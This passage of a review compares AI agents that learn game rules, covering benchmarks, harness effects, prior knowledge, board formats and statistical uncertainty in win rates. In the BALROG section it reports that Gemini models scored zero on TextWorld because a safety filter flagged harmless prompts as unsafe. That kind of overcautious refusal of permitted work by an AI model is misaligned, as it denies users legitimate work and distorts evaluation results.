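The difference can also affect scores when actions are limited. In the tenth episode of *SynergyCorp*, three models faced the same new bosses with 30 actions. Opus 5 had learned which objects on a boss's desk went with which preferred actions, so it could often choose correctly at once, and it scored 137, the maximum. Gemini 3.5 Flash used one action to test each boss and scored 84. Sonnet 5 tested each boss's preferences again and scored 67.

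Li and colleagues chose these runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show how common each behavior is. But they fit the results for re-shuffled games, where Opus 5 kept much more of its improvement than Sonnet 5 did.

Knowing the rules doesn't guarantee a good plan. In *Haunted Inn*, Opus 5 correctly stated which guests couldn't share certain rooms or stay next to each other. But it gave each guest the first suitable room, and the last guest had nowhere safe to stay. In the next episode it reserved rooms for the guests who had fewer options.

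In Learn2Play Bench, people seem to have repeated themselves less than the agents. On the games that repeat exactly, Li and colleagues compared the top three human players in each game with six versions of Opus 5. Consecutive episodes had an average similarity of 0.54 for people and 0.66 for the agents, where 1 means identical moves. One of the six versions had no memory, so it may have repeated moves simply because it had no record of having tried them. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best in the next episode 13 times out of 39, and the agents did so 52 times out of 238. That difference could easily be due to chance.

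### Training a model to discover rules

The agents in Learn2Play Bench keep what they learn in text, but a model can also store it in its weights. Ning and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen models on 22 of their puzzle games with hidden rules. The models earned one point for each level solved and half a point for finishing a game, and lost a small amount for each call. Training took 5,280 episodes. The researchers then picked the version of each model that did best on eight other games and tested it on 17 private ones.

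The models improved on games whose rules were absent from training. Some of the eight games used to choose a model version were built from unfamiliar rule elements, and the models initially scored near zero on them. By the end of training, they did about as well on these games as on the others. They couldn't have memorized the rules of these games, so they must have learned something more general. This may have been either a better way to experiment or familiarity with the controls and message format that all the games share.

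### Learning by watching

In *BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026), the learner does not play a game. It is given pairs of 15-by-15 grids, one from before a change and one from after it. A program hidden from the learner makes the change. Each step of the program selects one or more objects and changes them, for example by rotating an object or moving it up by its own height. The learner is not told which pairs share a program.

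There are eight levels, and the programs get longer from one to the next. Before training on a level, the learner takes a test for that level, and if it passes, it skips the training. Skipping is meant to show that it can reuse what it has learned on longer programs. If it fails, it trains on 250,000 pairs and then takes a test of 10,000 tasks, where it must score 80 percent to move on. Each task has two to five example pairs made by one program and a new grid to which the learner must apply the same change.

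The benchmark has four modes, with one, two or three objects. Most learners failed the first level in all four modes. The table gives the percentage of first-level tasks that each learner solved.

| Learner | One object | Two objects | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer that writes the new grid directly | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Network with one continuous code per change | 16 | 11 | 6 |
| Network with one code from a fixed list | 53 | 16 | 9 |
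| NEO, which uses a sequence of codes | 86 | 37 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, with no training on the pairs | 59 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with no training on the pairs | 58 | 51 | 52 |

The Transformer could be adjusted to reproduce almost every example pair, but it did so without learning the change and failed most of the new grids. The network with continuous codes had a milder form of the same problem. On tasks with one object and one step, it got all the examples right but the new grid wrong 24 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for NEO.

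NEO builds a program from a learned list of operations, which helped it combine those operations. It solved 88 percent of two-step tasks with one object, while the network with a single code solved 62 percent. NEO was the only learner to reach the second level, and it did so only with one object.

In 25 percent of the one-step tasks where only one of two objects should change, NEO made the right change to the wrong object. In one case, both "the rightmost object" and "the first object in reading order" fit the examples, but they picked out different objects in the new grid. NEO's answer matched the rightmost one. Programs in this mode never select an object because it is rightmost, so a learner could have ruled out that explanation from its training.

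Baek and colleagues also tested a learner that started with both the true operations and software that carried them out correctly, so it only had to find a program that explained the examples.

| Mode | Levels passed, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| One object, fixed set of operations | 8 |
| One object, new operations at later levels | 5 |
| Two objects, fixed set of operations | 3 |
| Three objects, new operations at later levels | 0 |

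Discovering the operations seems to be the main difficulty with one object, since a learner that already has them does much better. With three objects, even a learner that has all the operations fails, because it is too hard to choose which ones to apply and to what. The researchers chose this learner's settings using the public test, so its results may be a little too high.

This learner can also skip a level without reusing anything it has learned. Before any training, its search procedure solved about 85 percent of first-level tasks with one object, which was enough to skip the level. A skipped level is therefore good evidence of reuse only if an untrained copy of the learner fails the same test.

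GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the trained learners when there was more than one object, but it fell short of the 80 percent mark in every mode. Each of its scores comes from only 100 tasks. In more than half of its readable wrong answers, the objects had the right shapes and colors but the wrong positions. In one, an object two cells high should have moved up two cells, but the model moved it up three. The model saw only the examples in each task, so its scores don't show what it could learn from a long series of observations.

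### What can be compared

The studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| Study | What the agent knows at the start | What changes between levels or episodes | When the agent moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMPA | its avatar, the walls and the language of the rules | the layout | after a win |
| Reason to Play, reasoning models | general advice about grid games | the layout, with added rules | after two wins in a row |
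| Learn2Play Bench | the goal and the available actions | nothing, or details such as characters and menus | after every episode |
| BabyTheorist | nothing about the operations | longer programs, sometimes new operations | after scoring 80 percent |

Despite their differences, the three studies from 2026 all show that a model's first success can depend on something much narrower than the rule, such as a memorized route, a memorized menu position, or a change that fits only the examples. The researchers found these weaknesses by making the agent win again, changing the details, or testing it on a new grid. EMPA is less prone to this problem because it stores explicit rules and makes a new plan for each layout.

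Learn2Play Bench and BabyTheorist also show that an agent can know the rules and still plan badly. A poor score on a later level may therefore mean that the agent forgot the rule, or that it remembered the rule but planned badly. Asking the agent to state the rule, or giving it the rule as Ning and colleagues did with their rule card, can help distinguish the two.

The scores can't be combined because a learning slope of 3.5, a win rate of 65 percent and a factor of ten in efficiency measure different things. Even EMPA's results are hard to compare between studies. In 2021 it learned *Bait* and *Zelda* about as fast as people, but in Reason to Play, a newer version won 6 percent of levels in *Bait* and 13 percent in *Zelda*. The later study's games have nine levels and more rules, but it is unclear whether these explain such a large drop.

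Most of the results also don't directly measure how much playing earlier levels helped on later ones. The version of Opus 5 without memory helps measure this in Learn2Play Bench, as do the blank files in TheoryCoder-2. Neither EMPA nor the models in Reason to Play had to start a later level with their knowledge erased.

None of the studies was designed to test whether a player can give up an old rule. Some of the 90 games in the EMPA study would have suited such a test. In ordinary *Aliens* the player shoots the aliens, while in one variant the player wins by destroying the base that protects the player. But nobody played more than one variant of the same game. Botos and colleagues write that their later levels never contradict earlier rules, though *Avoid George* seems to be an exception, since candy calms annoyed citizens in its early levels and makes them disappear in later ones. The researchers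 recommend adding games in which a safe object becomes deadly or a rule reverses.

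## Comparing agents across papers and suites

An agent that wins 60 percent of its Sokoban games in one paper isn't necessarily better than one that wins 50 percent in another. The two agents may have had different software, different information or different descriptions of the board, and the researchers may have run too few games to show which agent is better. Some of these differences affect scores more than replacing one leading model with another does.

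### One model in two harnesses

In the main test of Learn2Play Bench, the set of text games with invented rules, every model ran in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that can use files and a command line. Li and colleagues also ran two of the models in their makers' own coding agents, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. The peak score is the score of the best episode in each trial, averaged over three trials per game and then over the 20 games.

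| Model | Harness | Peak score | Average score | Tokens per episode (millions) | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 0.54 | $2.57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 0.71 | $0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | 0.32 | $0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | 0.49 | $0.14 |

Sol's peak score rose by 17.3 points and Opus 5's by 7.3. Judging by the variation between trials, the standard error of each gain is about 3 points, so Sol's gain is almost certainly real and Opus 5's probably is. In OpenCode, Opus 5 was 17.5 points ahead of Sol. If one paper had tested Opus 5 in OpenCode and another had tested Sol in Codex, the two models would have looked about equal.

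Claude Code used about 30 percent more tokens than OpenCode but cost a quarter as much, probably because more of its input was cached. Codex cost about 20 percent more than OpenCode.

Li and colleagues suggest that the models do better in these harnesses because their developers trained them there. That is plausible, but nobody ran Sol in Claude Code or Opus 5 in Codex, so the results don't show whether a harness is better in general or only better for the model it was paired with.

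Other results from the same benchmark suggest that a harness that does well in a comparison on one model may be a poor choice for another. In a simple harness with no memory between episodes, Opus 5 had a peak of 53.4 and GPT-5 Mini had a peak of 48.7. OpenCode raised Opus 5's peak by 21 points but lowered GPT-5 Mini's by 15, to the worst result of all 31 combinations of model and harness. The harness can also change a conclusion about transfer, since changing the games between episodes slowed Sol's improvement in OpenCode but not in Codex.

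OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). A model that scored 80 percent with the standard setup would rank above Astra if both were listed by their standard scores, but below it in a table that used Astra's higher score. The standard score is better for comparing Astra with other models, though the higher one better shows what Astra can do with suitable software.

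The best remedy is to run each model twice, once in a harness that all the models share and once in the harness its maker recommends. If a researcher can run each model only once, the shared harness gives results that are easier to interpret, although it may still suit some models better than others.

### What the agent knows before it starts

In Reason to Play, DeepSeek V3.2 won 65 percent of levels and EMPA won 64 percent, but they had different advantages. Botos and colleagues point out that every kind of agent in their study had some relevant information. EMPA had a simulator and the language in which the rules are written. The reinforcement learning agents trained on the levels themselves. The language models had whatever their training data contained, which nobody outside the companies can check. These advantages can't be measured on a common scale, so there is no way to adjust the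 scores for them.

Language models may well have been trained on text about the games in this report. Sokoban is decades old, and the rule files for GVGAI's games and the source code of BabyAI have been public for years. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) argue that memorization is of little use in *BALROG*, their suite of six games for language models, because generators make new layouts. But new layouts protect much less against memorized rules than against memorized routes. A model trained on BabyAI's code, for example, may have learned that a key opens a door of its own color before it plays.

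A model doesn't always use its knowledge of a game when playing it. In the dungeon game *NetHack*, GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly described rotten food as very dangerous when researchers asked. Exposure to a game during training may therefore help a model, but the size of the advantage has to be measured.

The easiest way to reduce this advantage is to rename the objects as colors, as Botos and colleagues did. This removes the hints in the names but not those in how the objects behave. If an orange object vanishes when the avatar touches it, and a green one then lets the avatar through, a model trained on data about many games can still guess that they are a key and a door. Similarly, a grid full of objects that move when pushed looks like Sokoban whatever the objects are called.

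Invented rules control for more prior knowledge, because a model can't have read rules that didn't exist when it was trained, but they don't control for general skills. In *Model Auditor*, one of the Learn2Play games, the player has to predict the output of an unknown machine. Opus 5 wrote a program to search for the machine's settings, then used Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving sets of equations, to check whether another answer would fit equally well. It scored 100 in both episodes where it used programs. This is a real ability, but it comes from knowing mathematics and programming, and an agent without that knowledge could be just as good at learning rules from play.

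Counterintuitive rules can also put a knowledgeable agent at a disadvantage. A model that expects hard work to lead to promotion will start *SynergyCorp* with a false belief that an agent with no prior knowledge doesn't have. Once researchers publish invented rules, later models may train on them, so the test needs new or secret games.

A more informative approach is to vary how much prior knowledge the agent can use and measure the effect on its score. A researcher can run the same agent with the original names, with colors in place of the names, and with one familiar rule reversed. If the score barely changes, prior knowledge probably contributed little. The equivalent for a reinforcement learning agent is to report how many steps it trained for and whether it trained on the test layouts.

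### Agentick

*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) provides 37 grid tasks in which reinforcement learning agents and language models can play the same layouts. The tasks include mazes, Sokoban, chains of colored keys and doors, and herding sheep into a pen. Each task has four difficulty settings, and the standard test uses 25 fixed seeds per setting, for a total of 3,700 episodes per agent. Each position is available as a text grid, an English description, a structured list, a picture, and a set of numerical arrays.

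The score compares an agent's reward with that of random moves and that of a reference program written for the task:

```
score = (agent - random moves) / (reference program - random moves)
```

An agent that does no better than random play scores 0, and one that matches the reference program scores 1. Both reference points are fixed, so adding an agent to the comparison doesn't change the others' scores.

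The table shows a small open-weight language model before and after training on the reference programs' moves, as well as a larger commercial model and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| | Qwen3.5-4B, trained | GPT-5 mini | PPO | Qwen3.5-4B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on Agentick | 250,000 example moves | none | 2 million steps per task and difficulty | none |
| Overall | 0.447 | 0.309 | 0.287 | 0.228 |
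| Navigation | 0.568 | 0.456 | 0.250 | 0.223 |
| Planning | 0.557 | 0.334 | 0.402 | 0.313 |
| Reasoning | 0.445 | 0.131 | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Memory | 0.413 | 0.348 | 0.283 | 0.248 |
| Generalization | 0.350 | 0.437 | 0.163 | 0.327 |
| Several agents | 0.348 | 0.150 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The trained model leads overall and in four categories. GPT-5 mini leads in generalization, which covers tasks such as inferring a rule from a few demonstrations, and PPO leads in tasks with other characters to help, chase or avoid. The best agent's improvement over random moves is less than half that of the reference programs.

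Berseth makes clear that the agents were not equally prepared, even though they faced the same tasks. PPO trained 148 separate networks, one for each combination of task and difficulty. These networks saw small grayscale images, in which a gold key may be hard to tell from a red one, while the language models saw a text grid. The comparison is therefore between whole approaches, including their training and inputs.

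How agents rank also depends on the difficulty of the levels. PPO succeeded in 61 percent of the easiest episodes and GPT-5 mini in 49 percent, but on the hardest episodes PPO fell to 10 percent and GPT-5 mini to 19 percent. Two papers could therefore rank these agents in opposite orders if one used only easy layouts and the other only hard ones.

Agentick provides another measure of the harness effect. The untrained Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.023 when it had to answer at once and 0.228, about ten times as much, when the prompt asked for two to four sentences of reasoning first. After training on 250,000 moves, the model scored almost the same without the reasoning (0.447) as with it (0.444).

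Some of the category scores are hard to interpret. Neither prompt includes any earlier steps, so the language models had no memory of them, and PPO saw only the last four images. They still scored between 0.25 and 0.41 on the memory tasks. One of these tasks, walking past tempting traps to a distant goal, probably doesn't require memory. The software also cut off every answer at 100 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that normally reason at length.

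### How the board is written down

A small change in how a game state is described can decide whether an agent seems to understand a rule. When Ahmed and colleagues first tested TheoryCoder-2 on BabyAI, they listed an open door as an `open_door` object and a closed one as a `closed_door` object. The agent's language model had to write functions that checked whether a door was open, and some of these wrongly relied on an open door disappearing from the list. They then listed every door as one kind of object with two properties, closed and locked, and the language model consistently wrote correct functions.

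The game was the same both times. The mistake is easy to understand, because under the first description, opening a door removes one object from the list and adds another. But a reader who saw only the first result might have concluded that the agent couldn't learn about doors.

Researchers can reasonably fix a confusing description, but they can bias a comparison if they adjust the format until their own agent works and then give the same format to rival agents that might have performed better with another. A good precaution is to choose two formats in advance, run every agent with both and report both results.

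Two formats that are meant to be equivalent may also contain different information. Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.228 on Agentick with the text grid and 0.181 with the English description, and Berseth suggests that compact grids suit spatial reasoning better. In the published example of a room with two locked doors, however, the English version gives a direction and distance for each key, each door and the goal, but omits the walls inside the room, all of which the grid shows. The lower score may therefore reflect missing information rather than the model's difficulty with prose. Repeating the test with the walls added to the description would show which explanation is right.

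### Comparing agents with people

Measured human performance depends on which players the researchers count. Between 21 and 30 college students played each Learn2Play game. Li and colleagues compared the best human player in each game with the agents, and report that these players reached higher peaks than any agent.

| Player | Peak score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
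| Best three | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| Best five | 75.1 | 47.1 |
| All participants | 43.6 | 31.2 |
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |

In this study, 30 of the 31 combinations of model and harness had a higher peak than the average participant, though it is also true that people beat the best agent.

The top row doesn't describe any one person, because the best player can be different in each game. Its scores also partly reflect luck, since the researchers picked these players by the same peak scores they reported. The agent's figure is an average of three trials with no selection. For Opus 5 in Claude Code, the published variation between trials implies a standard deviation of roughly 17 points within a typical game. The best of 25 draws from a bell curve is about two standard deviations above the average, so choosing the agent's best run out of 25 would probably add far more than the 2.5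 points by which people lead. When all episodes are counted instead of only the best one, the agent already scores higher than the selected players.

A fair test would compare the median person with the median run, or the best of 25 people with the best of 25 runs. Both sides should also have the same tools, but only the agents could write code, not the students.

Time limits create a different problem. In Reason to Play, people had 60 seconds per level, while the models had a budget of steps. A person who spends 20 seconds working out what an object does loses a third of their time. A model can reason for several minutes without using a step, and nothing in the game moves while it does. If the game has no moving characters, researchers can give people a step limit too, with no time limit. If it does have them, the pause makes it easier for the model to dodge them, and the best option is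 to record both steps and time for everyone.

### How certain a win rate is

GVGAI-LLM reports five runs on each of five layouts. On *Escape*, DeepSeek-r3.2 won 15 of its 25 runs, or 60 percent. Li and colleagues calculate a 95 percent confidence interval with Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual one when there are few runs or the rate is close to 0 or 100 percent. With *p* as the win rate, *n* as the number of runs and *z* as 1.96:

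```
middle = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
margin = z × √( p(1 - p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)
```

For *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 25, the middle is 0.587 and the margin is 0.179, so the interval runs from 41 to 77 percent.

This calculation treats the 25 runs as independent, but five runs on the same layout tend to have similar results. Suppose the agent won all five runs on three layouts and none on the other two. The repeats would then add almost nothing, and the evidence about *Escape* in general would be three successes in five layouts, which gives an interval of 23 to 88 percent with *n* = 5. The true uncertainty usually lies between these two cases, and a reader can judge where only if the paper gives the wins on each layout.

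Playing 25 layouts once each gives better evidence of how well an agent plays a game than playing five layouts five times each. Repeated runs mainly show how reliable an agent is on a given layout.

Li and colleagues also compared every pair of models on each layout and found no significant difference in any of the 697 tests. As in their test of adding history, five runs per model are too few. If one model wins all five runs and the other loses all five, the probability of a result that extreme by chance is about 0.008. With their correction for the number of tests, at least 111 of the 697 comparisons would have needed a result that extreme for any to count as significant. With nine runs per model, a single comparison in which one model won every run and the other lost every run would have been enough.

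Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between win rates of 60 and 50 percent, a researcher needs nearly 400 independent runs per agent. Testing both agents on the same layouts and comparing their results on each one can reduce this number, because a hard layout then counts against both.

The number of runs often differs too. The human win rate in Reason to Play comes from 1,728 level attempts by 32 people, while each language model played each game only once. Wilson's formula gives intervals of 55 to 73 percent for DeepSeek V3.2, which won 70 of 108 levels, and 57 to 71 percent for EMPA, which won 104 of 162, so the one-point difference between their win rates doesn't show that either agent is better. Even these intervals are too narrow, because a model that failed an early level lost the later ones too.

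### BALROG and averages over unlike games

BALROG tests language models on BabyAI and five harder games: the survival game *Crafter*, the text adventures of *TextWorld*, the puzzle game *Baba Is AI* (in which the player rearranges the rules), several MiniHack tasks, and *NetHack*. Paglieri and colleagues estimate that people master the BabyAI tasks in seconds and *NetHack* in years.

Each game is scored from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the average of the six, but the scores measure different things. In BabyAI, MiniHack and *Baba Is AI*, an episode earns 100 for success and 0 otherwise. The other games give partial credit. *Crafter* counts the share of milestones a player reaches, and *NetHack* uses the deepest dungeon level and highest experience level reached, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks. An agent that always gets halfway would score 0 in BabyAI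 and about 50 in *Crafter*.

In the original 2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 32.6 and GPT-4o 32.3 with text alone. The standard error of the difference is about 2.4, so the two were tied. Llama 3.1 70B came third with 27.9, and it and Llama 3.2 90B had the best scores on *Baba Is AI*. No model scored above 1.5 on *NetHack*, so the game lowered every average by about the same amount and hardly affected the order. That top score came from o1-preview, which the researchers tested only on *NetHack*.

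The Gemini models scored zero on *TextWorld* because Google's software flagged the prompts as unsafe, although they contained nothing dangerous. A model that would otherwise have scored 30 on that game loses 5 points from its overall average, slightly more than the gap between first and third place. It would be better to mark such a result as missing and publish the six scores next to the average.

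BALROG's public leaderboard mixes models and harnesses, because it accepts both new models, which normally play without special prompting, and new prompting strategies for existing models. Paglieri and colleagues kept the last 16 observations in the prompt, but submitters may choose a different number. According to BALROG's website, the maintainers update the ranking every Monday and mark entries with open code. Those entries are the easiest to compare, because a reader can check whether they differ in the model, the harness or both.

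### Whether a ranking carries over

Few agents have been tested in two suites with the same model version and harness, so there is little direct evidence that an agent's rank in one suite predicts its rank in another. Comparing agents' ranks across parts of a single suite gives some idea of whether it would.

Rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. For the eleven models that played Learn2Play Bench in OpenCode, the rank correlation between peak scores on the ten repeating games and on the ten re-shuffled ones is 0.87. The largest changes in rank were Kimi K3's rise from sixth to third and Claude Sonnet 5's fall from seventh to tenth. This is probably close to the highest agreement to expect between two suites, since one team wrote all the games and used one harness.

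Agentick's results suggest that rankings carry over less well when they mix different kinds of agent. Among eight language-model agents, the rank correlation between the generalization tasks and the multi-agent tasks is about 0.86. Adding two PPO agents lowers it to about 0.25, because they came first and second on the multi-agent tasks but sixth and last on generalization. Ten agents are too few for a precise estimate, and several of them are versions of the same model. Still, a ranking of language models on one suite is probably a fair guide to their order on a similar one, while a reinforcement learning agent's position among them may not carry over at all.

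### Old models in new papers

The TheoryCoder-2 paper is dated February 2026, but its agent uses GPT-4o, from May 2024, and the strongest baseline is o4-mini, from April 2025. TheoryCoder-2 was the only agent in the study to solve both the first and third Boss layouts. That result depends on the models of the time, and a current model might solve both layouts without any special software. The comparison between keeping the agent's files and starting with blank ones will probably remain useful for longer, because both versions use the same language model.

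Scores can differ greatly between one model generation and the next. On Agentick, Qwen3-4B scored 0.085 and the newer Qwen3.5-4B, which is the same size, scored 0.228. Berseth tested only the cheaper versions of the commercial models because of cost, so readers can infer little about the strongest ones from these scores. The paper also calls one model Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in its description of the experiments but Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in its results, so it is unclear which version earned the score.

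Rerunning the main comparison on a current model is often affordable. Agentick's full test of GPT-5 mini cost about $180. If the researchers publish their harness and seeds, others can repeat the test when new models come out.

### What a paper needs to state

Readers can compare a result with others if the paper gives:

- the exact version of each model, the dates of the runs, and settings such as the limit on the length of an answer
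- the harness, including the full prompt, the history it keeps, the tools it offers and the number of moves per call
- what each agent knew or practiced beforehand, and whether the game was public before the model's training
- an example of a position exactly as the agent received it
- the layouts or task families in the test, with their seeds, and the number of runs and wins on each
- the step limit, the call budget, the tokens and money spent, and how unfinished runs count
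- the scores of random moves and of a fixed reference player on the same layouts
- how many people played, how the researchers chose whose scores to report, and what time limits and tools they had
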